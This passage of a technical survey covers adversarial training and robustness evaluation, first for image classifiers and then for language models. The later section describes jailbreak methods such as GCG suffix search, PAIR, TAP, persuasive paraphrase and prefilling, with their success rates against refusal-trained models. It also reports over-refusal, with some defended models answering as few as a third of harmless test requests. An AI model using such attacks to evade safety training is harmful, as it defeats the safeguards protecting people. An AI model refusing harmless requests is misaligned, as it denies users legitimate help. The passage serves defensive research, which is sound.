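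The MNIST result is less reassuring, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat the best gradient attack by two points, and this can indicate gradient masking. But Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including one trained for provable robustness. It reduced that network's accuracy to 93.97%, compared with 94.88% for the best gradient attack in the set, and the network's designers had proved an accuracy of at least 93.32%. Gradient attacks therefore seem to work less well on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, whatever the training method. The gap is wider on the Mądry network, but MultiTargeted, which uses gradients, had already reduced accuracy there to 88.36%.

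### Variants of adversarial training that failed

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks in this way, not counting defences that use randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the accuracy given in the original paper. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. Some of the worst results came from modified forms of adversarial training.

The next table covers CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. The last column shows how much further the other three attacks lowered accuracy after APGD-CE, in percentage points.

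| Training method | Reported | APGD-CE | All four | Further drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% | 0.71 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.47% | 2.19 |
| FGSM from a random start, Wong and colleagues | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.21% | 2.69 |
| PGD with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | 58% | 57.00% | 53.42% | 3.58 |
| MMA training | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.44% | 8.68 |
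| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 34.22% | 22.42 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% | 27.78 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, Wang and Zhang | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% | 29.74 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% | 34.95 |

For the last four methods, a careful cross-entropy attack would have seemed to confirm the reported accuracy. The other attacks then lowered accuracy by a further 22 to 35 points, leaving the networks 7 to 15 points less robust than the older Mądry network they had appeared to beat. Carlini and colleagues call this pattern overfitting. Here it occurred in ordinary-sized networks and without the sudden collapse seen in FGSM training. Each method changed the Mądry recipe in its own way, so we can't tell from the table which changes were responsible.

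Plain PGD training does much better, but not perfectly. The network from Rice and colleagues lost another 3.58 points of accuracy to the attacks run after APGD-CE, five times as many as the Mądry network. Some of this loss may not be due to overfitting, because Robey and colleagues showed that maximising cross-entropy can lead even an exact search away from a misclassified point.

AutoAttack also lowered the reported accuracy of Wong and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained with single-step FGSM, from 88.77% to 82.93%. This test used a budget of 0.3, which was too large for their exact verification. The accuracy fell by 5.84 points, compared with 1.12 for the Mądry network, but the Mądry figure already included 50 random starts, so there were fewer successful attacks left for AutoAttack to find.

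### Defences that hid their gradients

Adversarial training looks even stronger when compared with other defences of its time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner completely broke six of the seven ICLR defences that relied on masked gradients, and partially broke the seventh. The other two defences they tested used adversarial training. The Mądry recipe had 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, while cascade adversarial training had only about 16% at half that budget.

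The seven defences hid their gradients in three ways, and each needed a different attack.

- Some put a step function or another operation with no useful slope in front of the classifier. The attack runs the real operation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- Some changed the image or the network at random, so that a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. The attack averages the gradient over many draws.
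- Some ran a long optimisation on each image before classifying it, which made gradients vanish or explode. The attack rewrites the problem in different variables or uses BPDA to skip the optimisation.

Thermometer encoding is the most relevant of the seven because its designers combined it with Madry-style training. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Gradient descent can't handle the jumps between these encoded values, so the designers built a special attack for the encoded images. They trained on seven steps of this attack and reported 80% accuracy against it.

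BPDA cut that accuracy to 30%, well below what the Mądry recipe achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a comparatively weak attack. The case is close to a controlled test of the overfitting argument, because only the encoding and the training attack differed from the Mądry recipe. It also shows that a training attack can take several steps and still be weak.

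In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network had reduced accuracy to 67%. This was a warning, because an attacker with no access to the defended network had done better than the designers' direct attack.

Attacks can also overfit. A defence that randomly resized and padded each image had 32.8% accuracy against an attack built on a small fixed set of resizing patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. When their own attack averaged over the full range of patterns, the defence's accuracy fell to zero.

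### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
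- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

An attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget should do at least as well as one with less, so if it does worse, its search has failed.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. They studied defences that inject random noise and concluded that the five signs do not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had said much the same about their list.

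Croce and Hein's results include examples without any random noise. On the adversarial interpolation network, Square Attack left 66.88% accuracy and APGD-CE left 71.40%, so the gradient-free attack did better and the second sign was present. On Wang and Zhang's network, Square Attack left 64.22% and APGD-CE left 59.09%. Comparing these two attacks would not have revealed a problem, although the network's accuracy under all four attacks was only 29.35%. The Mądry MNIST network showed the sign, but its accuracy was only slightly overstated. A warning sign is therefore a reason to try stronger attacks, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy will be lost.

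### Adaptive attacks and the ranking in 2026

AutoAttack uses the same settings on every defence, which makes results comparable, but a new defence can happen to block all four of its attacks. Athalye and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They compare this to a final evaluation on test data. If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new adaptive attack.

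RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy anyone has established. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 ranking for L-infinity changes of 8/255 had 98 defended networks. The two figures were identical for most of them, but that may only mean that nobody had tried a stronger attack.

Eleven entries give better evidence because their designers had also run the MultiTargeted attack, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points further than AutoAttack did. These entries include networks from Gowal, Qin and others' study of the limits of adversarial training, described in the previous section.

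The large differences are on networks with an unusual added component.

| Network | AutoAttack | Lowest known | How the lower figure was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse added to another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE block added to an adversarially trained network | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus examples transferred from the original network |
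| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after training, seemed to raise the top-ranked network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. AutoAttack with BPDA reduced the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, lower than the original's. The neural ODE block, which passes the image's features through a simulated dynamical system, seemed to add nearly five points to the accuracy of a network that had 66.56%. Adversarial examples from the original network showed that the modified one was weaker. The techniques that revealed these false gains were the same ones that had broken the ICLR defences six years earlier, in 2018.

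The k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with this defence to 0.16%.

The Mądry network ranked 79th, and its lowest known accuracy was still 44.04%, one test image away from the figure MultiTargeted reached in 2019. The top-ranked network, which was much larger and trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 73.71%. No entry is dated later than 2024, so the ranking gives little information about recent defences.

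### Faults in the tests

An attack can also fail because of bugs in its code. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Only a very few consistently performed best. Many others had bugs that kept them from finding adversarial examples closer to the original images, or from running at all. A network that withstands many attacks may therefore have been tested against only a few effective ones.

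Newer methods try to make stronger attacks from existing ones. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches the loss partway through a PGD run, so that a search that stalls on one loss can continue on another.

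The second method shows how much the choice of loss can matter on an adversarially trained network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 47.14% under PGD with cross-entropy, 46.62% with the CW loss and 47.62% with the DLR loss. A run that used all three in turn reduced accuracy to 44.50%, close to the 43.93% that RobustBench lists under AutoAttack. Checking the cross-entropy result with the CW loss alone would have lowered the estimate by half a point and left most of the overestimate undetected.

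For a few networks, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy limits how far AutoAttack's estimate can be from the true value. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so AutoAttack overstates its robustness by at most 0.4 percentage points. But its designers trained it to be verifiable, and it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Nobody has a comparable lower bound for the Mądry CIFAR-10 network. The evidence that its true robust accuracy is near 44% is that several quite different attacks have reduced it to about that level and no further.

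## Robustness to other kinds of perturbation

The tests in the previous section used the same norm and budget as training. The Mądry networks look much weaker when an attacker may change the image in another way. Failure under a different norm does not by itself show overfitting to PGD, because the attacker can now make changes that training never covered, though some researchers call this failure overfitting too.

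### One bright pixel

Suppose an attacker raises one black background pixel to 0.9 in an image given to an MNIST network trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The network would not have been trained on this change, because it is three times the budget in L-infinity. Yet the change is tiny in L1, at 0.9, compared with the total of 235 that PGD can reach during training by moving all 784 pixels by 0.3.

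Now suppose that the wrong label's lead over the correct one is −2 + 5p, where p is the brightness of that pixel, and that no other pixel matters. At p = 0.3, the true worst case within the budget, the lead is −0.5 and the network classifies the image correctly. PGD finds this worst case easily because the lead rises linearly with p, so the attack gap is zero. At p = 0.9 the lead is 2.5 and the network misclassifies the image, which a better search during training would not have prevented.

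Some robustness carries over between norms. A change of at most 0.3 in L1 or L2 cannot move any pixel by more than 0.3, so a network that resists every L-infinity change of 0.3 resists these changes too. The tests below allow much larger changes, typically 1.5 or 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, which are enough to make at least one dark pixel very bright.

### The Mądry networks under other norms

Mądry and colleagues attacked their L-infinity-trained networks with L2-bounded PGD. They reported that the MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" even at an L2 limit of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse a person.

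In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the same network with a wider range of methods, including the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted label. This attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

| Test on MNIST | Normally trained network | Mądry network |
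|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.3, all attacks | 0% | 88% |
| L2 1.5, basic iterative method | 13% | 88% |
| L2 1.5, Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| L2 1.5, all attacks | 8% | 35% |
| 12 pixels changed by any amount, all attacks | 19% | 0% |

The gradient-based L2 test overstated the Mądry network's accuracy by at least 53 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' PGD test also overstated the median L2 distance to an adversarial example, putting it above 5, whereas the Boundary Attack found a median of 1.4.

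Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples for the Mądry network are as close to the original images in L2 and L0 as those for undefended networks. This understates the problem for L0, because changing a median of four pixels fooled the Mądry network, compared with nine for the normal one. For L2, the median distances were similar, at 1.4 for the Mądry network and 1.1 for the normal one, but the conclusion is slightly too negative. When perturbations were limited to an L2 distance of 1.5, the Mądry network still classified 35% of images correctly, compared with 8% for the normal network.

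An earlier attack had avoided the network's gradients by computing its examples elsewhere. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an L1 term to the quantity that the L2 version of CW minimises:

c · f(x′) + β · (L1 distance) + (L2 distance)²

With β = 0, EAD is the CW attack. A larger β favours larger changes to fewer pixels. Sharma and Chen built adversarial examples on three undefended networks and tried them on the Mądry network. At a confidence setting of κ = 30, EAD succeeded on 94.5% of images, with an average L1 change of 34 and an average L-infinity change of 0.97. CW at the same setting succeeded on 71.3%, with an average L1 change of 51. PGD succeeded on 99.9%, but only with an L-infinity budget of 0.8 and an average L1 change of 270.

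The attacks had no fixed budget, so these success rates do not give the network's accuracy at any particular L1 distance. The average change of 34 is also more than three times the L1 budget of 10 that later studies used. The experiment shows that the L-infinity limit excludes many attacks that alter relatively little of the image, but it is weak evidence about robustness to small L1 changes.

Raising the L-infinity budget to cover such attacks does not work. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a budget of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% on both attacked and unaltered images, about what it would score by always giving the same answer.

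### Threshold filters

Mądry and colleagues had inspected the MNIST network's first layer and found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter simply applies a threshold to each pixel. In the network from their secret-weights contest, one of the three is approximately

output = ReLU( 1.34 · (x − 0.3) )

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from x = 0 to at most 0.3, and the filter still outputs zero. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the filter provides real robustness by removing much of the attacker's influence.

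An L2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can raise the pixel to 0.9, which makes the filter output 0.80. But the filter's slope is zero below 0.3, so a gradient attack starting from the original image gets almost no information about which pixels to brighten. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) use this to explain why PGD works well on the network in L-infinity and badly in L1 and L2. They plotted the loss around two images and found sharp steps, and the successful gradient-free attack lay at right angles to the direction PGD had explored.

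The L2 result therefore involves two separate failures. The network is vulnerable to L2 changes because training did not cover them, and PGD fails to reveal the vulnerability because the threshold filters mask the gradients.

### Training on several norms

If training covered too few kinds of perturbation, an obvious remedy is to include more. Tramèr and Boneh ran a separate attack for each norm. Their "max" strategy trains on whichever of the resulting examples has the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

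The steepest direction in L1 changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, so ordinary PGD alters one pixel per step. A new attack, sparse L1 descent (SLIDE), instead alters a chosen share of the pixels at once. When that share stayed constant throughout CIFAR-10 training, the network overfitted and did not become generally robust. Choosing a random share between 0.5% and 20% for each attack solved the problem. The earlier failure was overfitting to the attack in the strict sense, because a detail of the search caused it while the norm stayed the same.

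Tramèr and Boneh also prove that robustness to two norms can be incompatible. Their example has two labels, +1 and −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 when the label is +1 and −0.02 when it is −1. An L-infinity change of 0.04 is enough to make all the weak features indicate the wrong label, and an L1 change of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature.

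When the L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features of an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak ones point to −1. An input labelled −1 shows the same pattern after the L1 attacker reverses its strong feature. Any answer that is right for one of these inputs is therefore wrong for the other, so the classifier's average accuracy under the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, the same as guessing.

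Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are much more complicated, and the conflict was far milder on CIFAR-10. There they used perturbation budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in L1.

| CIFAR-10 training | L-infinity accuracy | L1 accuracy | Accuracy under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "max" strategy | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

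The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images on which the network withstands both kinds of attack. If training on both norms had not reduced robustness to either one, union accuracy could have reached 66.2%.

MNIST was harder, and the "max" strategy reached a union accuracy of only 52.4% with perturbation budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1.

Maini, Wong and Kolter thought running the attacks separately was part of the problem, so in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* they combined them into one search, multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD tries a move in every norm, projects each result into that norm's budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. Using the same three MNIST budgets, they report a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with at most 42.1% for earlier methods. The improvement looks smaller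 against Tramèr and Boneh's own figure of 52.4%, although the two studies may have differed in their networks and test attacks. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for L-infinity, L2 and L1, MSD reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations.

Recent gains over MSD are modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to one or more of several expert networks. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on statistics of the weights, claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. Both sets allow an L1 change of 12, but one allows an L-infinity change of 2/255 and the other 8/255, so union accuracy is hard to interpret without the budgets.

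The term's definition also varies. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of the accuracies under L-infinity and L2 attacks. A network with 50% accuracy under one attack and 70% under the other would score 60% by this definition. It would score at most 50% by the usual definition, and only 20% if no image fooled it under both attacks.

### Varying the attack and the norm separately

A test that changes both the attack and the norm can't show which change caused a drop in accuracy. The MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against L-infinity perturbations had 91.1% accuracy under PGD in that norm and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack in L2. Based on those two results alone, the drop could be due to overfitting to PGD, the absence of L2 perturbations from training, or both.

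Their full results distinguish between these explanations. The table's gradient attacks are PGD for L-infinity and L2, and SLIDE for L1. The last column adds CW for L2 and EAD for L1, and an image counts as robust there only if every attack fails.

| Network and training | Test | Norm used in training? | Gradient attack | Gradient-free attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity | L-infinity 0.3 | Yes | 91.1% | 98.5% | 91.1% |
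| MNIST, L-infinity | L2 2.0 | No | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| MNIST, L2 | L2 2.0 | Yes | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, three norms | L2 2.0 | Yes | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | L1 7.8 | No | 19.4% | 52.7% | 16.4% |

Overfitting to an attack can be tested by keeping the norm and budget from training and changing the attack. The L-infinity MNIST network passes this test, since the gradient-free attack does worse than PGD. Testing for perturbations that training did not cover requires switching to another norm and running several attacks there. The CIFAR-10 network fails in L1, but the gradient attack is the stronger one, so there is no sign of gradient masking, and the failure comes from the limits of what training covered. The L-infinity MNIST network also fails in its new norm, and there PGD misses most of the failure. CW would not have revealed it either, since accuracy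 under CW was 78.4%.

The network trained on three norms matters most for the question of overfitting to PGD. Its training included a strong attack, L2 PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 2. In a test with the same norm and budget, its accuracy was 75.7% under PGD but 56.0% under the combined attacks. That gap of 19.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the network trained on L2 alone, fits Carlini and colleagues' definition of attack overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh found that the network had learned threshold filters to resist L-infinity changes, and that these filters also masked its gradients in L1 and L2.

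The table also shows that PGD training can have a degenerate minimum like the one described earlier for FGSM. The L-infinity network had almost no true robustness to L2 changes, yet it scored 78.1% under L2 PGD, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on L2 PGD. The L2-trained network could therefore have lowered its training loss by learning the same filters, but training found a much more robust solution with a higher loss. Adding L-infinity examples to the training created an incentive to learn the filters.

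### Perturbations unseen in training

Training on more norms still leaves out other kinds of perturbation. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one whose permitted perturbations include all those used in training and some others.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark with four new attacks, to measure robustness to attacks not seen in training. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to such attacks, and that L-infinity tests gave a narrow picture of a network's robustness.

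Training on small pixel changes can still help against some larger alterations. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. It takes a network already trained against L-infinity attacks, trains it for three more epochs on one attack at a time, and measures its accuracy under all 21 before and after. Training on Lp-bounded attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which usually means changes such as hue, brightness and rotation, while training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness.

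An attacker can also combine changes that training covered only separately. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on both L-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts, then attacked them with mixtures. A mixture might use half the permitted noise and a rotation of up to 15 degrees, half the permitted 30. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% under the separate attacks to 56.0% under the mixtures, and on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity with L1 noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

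### Whether single-norm robustness is overfitting

Schott and colleagues write that the Mądry defence "overfits on the L∞ metric", and they question whether the network has learned what a digit looks like. They point out that turning every pixel black or white before classification gives the same median L-infinity distance as the Mądry network, 0.34, although accuracy at a distance of 0.3 is lower, at 64% compared with 88%. Sharma and Chen object that an L-infinity limit is an unrealistic constraint on an attacker. *Auto-ART* (2026) calls models trained only in L-infinity "catastrophically vulnerable to other norms".

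Tramèr and Boneh call the charge of overfitting "somewhat unfair", because the network resists L-infinity changes, as it was trained to do. They add that a trade-off between norms may be unavoidable. Mądry and colleagues had stated which perturbations were permitted before describing their method, and left broader measures of visual similarity to future research.

The defenders have the better case about what "overfitting" means. Schott and colleagues' own alternative learns a separate generative model of each digit and never trains on adversarial examples, yet its accuracy is 80% at an L2 budget of 1.5 and 8% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Its robustness therefore depends on the norm even though it had no training attack to overfit to.

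The critics are right that an L-infinity guarantee leaves out many small changes that a real attacker could make. Pointing to the stated set of perturbations also doesn't excuse Mądry and colleagues' remark about L2, which went beyond that set and relied on an attack that the network's filters had made ineffective. The argument that robustness to different perturbations involves an unavoidable trade-off is weaker on photographs than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, adding L1 examples to the training raised L1 accuracy from 16.4% to 62.5% and lowered L-infinity accuracy by 5.3 points, so most of the vulnerability to L1 attacks came from the trainers' choice of which perturbations to cover.

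## The same question in language models

Deciding which changes to permit is even harder for text. A language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, reads a prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker looks for a prompt that makes it comply. Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse such prompts too, but it may learn to refuse only the kind produced by the attack used in training.

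### What changes when the input is text

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a standard test of 510 harmful requests and ran 18 attacks on 33 models. They point out that an image attacker makes a small change to a given input, whereas a text attacker may submit any prompt. Text attacks therefore have no agreed limit on how much the attacker may change.

This makes attack overfitting harder to define, because Carlini and colleagues' comparison requires attacks that share a budget. One text attack might add a string of tokens after the request, while another rewrites the request. A model trained against the first may fail against the second only because training never covered such prompts, as with a change of norm on images. Comparing attacks of the same kind comes closest to testing for overfitting, while using other kinds of attack tests how far the robustness carries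 over.

The search is also slower. Tokens are discrete, so an attack cannot nudge one in the direction of a gradient. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack that searches for a harmful suffix, combines gradients with trial and error. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes to produce one GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion weights.

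An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label, but another model usually has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues trained a judge that agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 64% to 88% for judges in earlier studies. Because a judge can mistake harmless answers for harmful ones or the reverse, an attack's measured success rate is not a strict bound on the worst case, although it is for images.

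Whether an attack succeeds also depends on chance, because language models usually choose their tokens with some randomness. *MixAT* (2025), a study of mixed training methods, sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt. More randomness hardly changed the average success rate but raised the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful. Exact verifiers cannot settle these questions, because they already run out of time on image networks far smaller than a language model.

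### Training on suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues also designed a defence, robust refusal dynamic defence (R2D2), that trains a model on GCG suffixes. To save time, it keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each of 500 updates, it takes eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five more GCG steps against the current weights, and trains the model on them. The loss makes the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and a third term preserves ordinary conversation. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

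They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without adversarial training. The table gives the share of HarmBench's text requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Kind of attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| GCG | Token search, used in training | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| AutoPrompt | Token search | 59.7% | 5.0% |
| PEZ | Token search | 62.0% | 2.8% |
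| GBDA | Token search | 63.1% | 0.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts written by people | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| PAP | Persuasive rewording | 32.4% | 24.8% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another model | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | Rewriting by another model | 67.8% | 61.9% |

The other token searches did no better than GCG, so their results give no sign of attack overfitting in the strict sense. But they are a weak check, because on average they also did worse than GCG on the other models. Related work suggests that robustness carries over between suffix lengths. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and others found that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones.

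Much less of the robustness carried over to attacks that rewrite the prompt. PAIR's success rate fell by 11.3 percentage points and TAP's by 5.9, compared with 63.1 for GCG. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may need to include several different attacks.

In the first two rows, the R2D2 model complied with 15.0% of plain requests but only 6.3% of those with an optimised suffix, so the attack made it refuse more often. On the 100 requests that come with a supporting passage of text, the figures were 48% and 21%. The model may have learned to treat the suffix as a reason to refuse, much as Kurakin and colleagues' image classifier learned to read the label from an FGSM pattern. If so, its low compliance under GCG overstates its robustness, even to the same requests without a suffix.

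Before adversarial training, Zephyr already complied with 67.8% of plain requests, and GCG raised that by only 1.6 points. Most of R2D2's improvement therefore came from learning to refuse requests that the model had previously answered without any attack.

### Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) attacks these numbers directly. Its attack takes ten gradient steps and keeps each token's change within an L2 budget, much like PGD on images. The altered embeddings usually match no real token and so can't be typed. Any attack that uses real text is therefore a held-out attack.

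They tested two versions. CAT uses a loss similar to R2D2's and, like R2D2, also trains on ordinary conversation data. CAPO needs no such data, because its loss compares the model's preference for the safe answer with the original model's preference. The attack success rates below come from 40 HarmBench requests. AutoDAN is another automated attack that rewrites prompts. The last column gives the share of 40 simple harmless prompts that the model answered.

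| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
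| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

Robustness to embedding changes carried over well to GCG and AutoDAN but unevenly to PAIR. With 40 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the fall from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral could be due to chance.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size broke every model, so the gradients were still useful for finding attacks. CAPO training without any attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points on either Gemma or Phi-3. The robustness therefore came from the attack and not from the extra training on refusals. Training Gemma with a single-step attack worked about as well as training it with ten steps, without the collapse that FGSM causes in image training, but they tested the single-step model only with GCG.

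The method needs far less computation than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues put the saving at 299-fold for CAPO, but they assumed 2,000 updates for R2D2. With the 500 updates that Mazeika and colleagues report, the saving is about 75-fold. Lower computation is still the usual reason for training on embeddings, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) explains. Theory has begun to address why training on embedding changes that match no text should help against attacks that use text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this in a simplified model, which is trained on embedding changes and then tested against a suffix attack on its original input.

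In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD to change the activations in four hidden layers, rather than the input, to push the model towards a particular harmful answer. They then trained the model to refuse despite the change. They hoped this would remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly, because hidden layers represent more abstract features than the input does.

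Their results for Llama 3 8B separate the effect of the training attacks from that of ordinary refusal training. None of the tests below uses those attacks.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
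| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompts combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the six tests, the success rate fell from 19.6% to 6.0% with refusal training alone, and to 1.8% with the attacks added. Refusal training alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the reduction, unlike in Xhonneux and colleagues' check. But it seemed to make the model more vulnerable to one of the six, PAIR. The measured side effects were small: accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that, in some cases, most of the answers their judge counted as harmful may not have been.

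### Starting the search from a paraphrase

MixAT combines real text with embedding changes. For half of the batches, it first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase made by PAP, then searches for the worst embedding change around that paraphrase. For the other half, it starts from the plain request. This resembles starting PGD from another attack's example, except that the permitted region moves with the starting point.

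*MixAT* compares this method with others on Zephyr 7B, using 40 HarmBench requests. The "any attack" column counts a request if at least one of the tests produced a harmful answer, much as AutoAttack combines its results on images. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of the 250 in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

| Training attack | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | Any attack | XSTest answered |
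|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| PAP paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| PAP and embeddings (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

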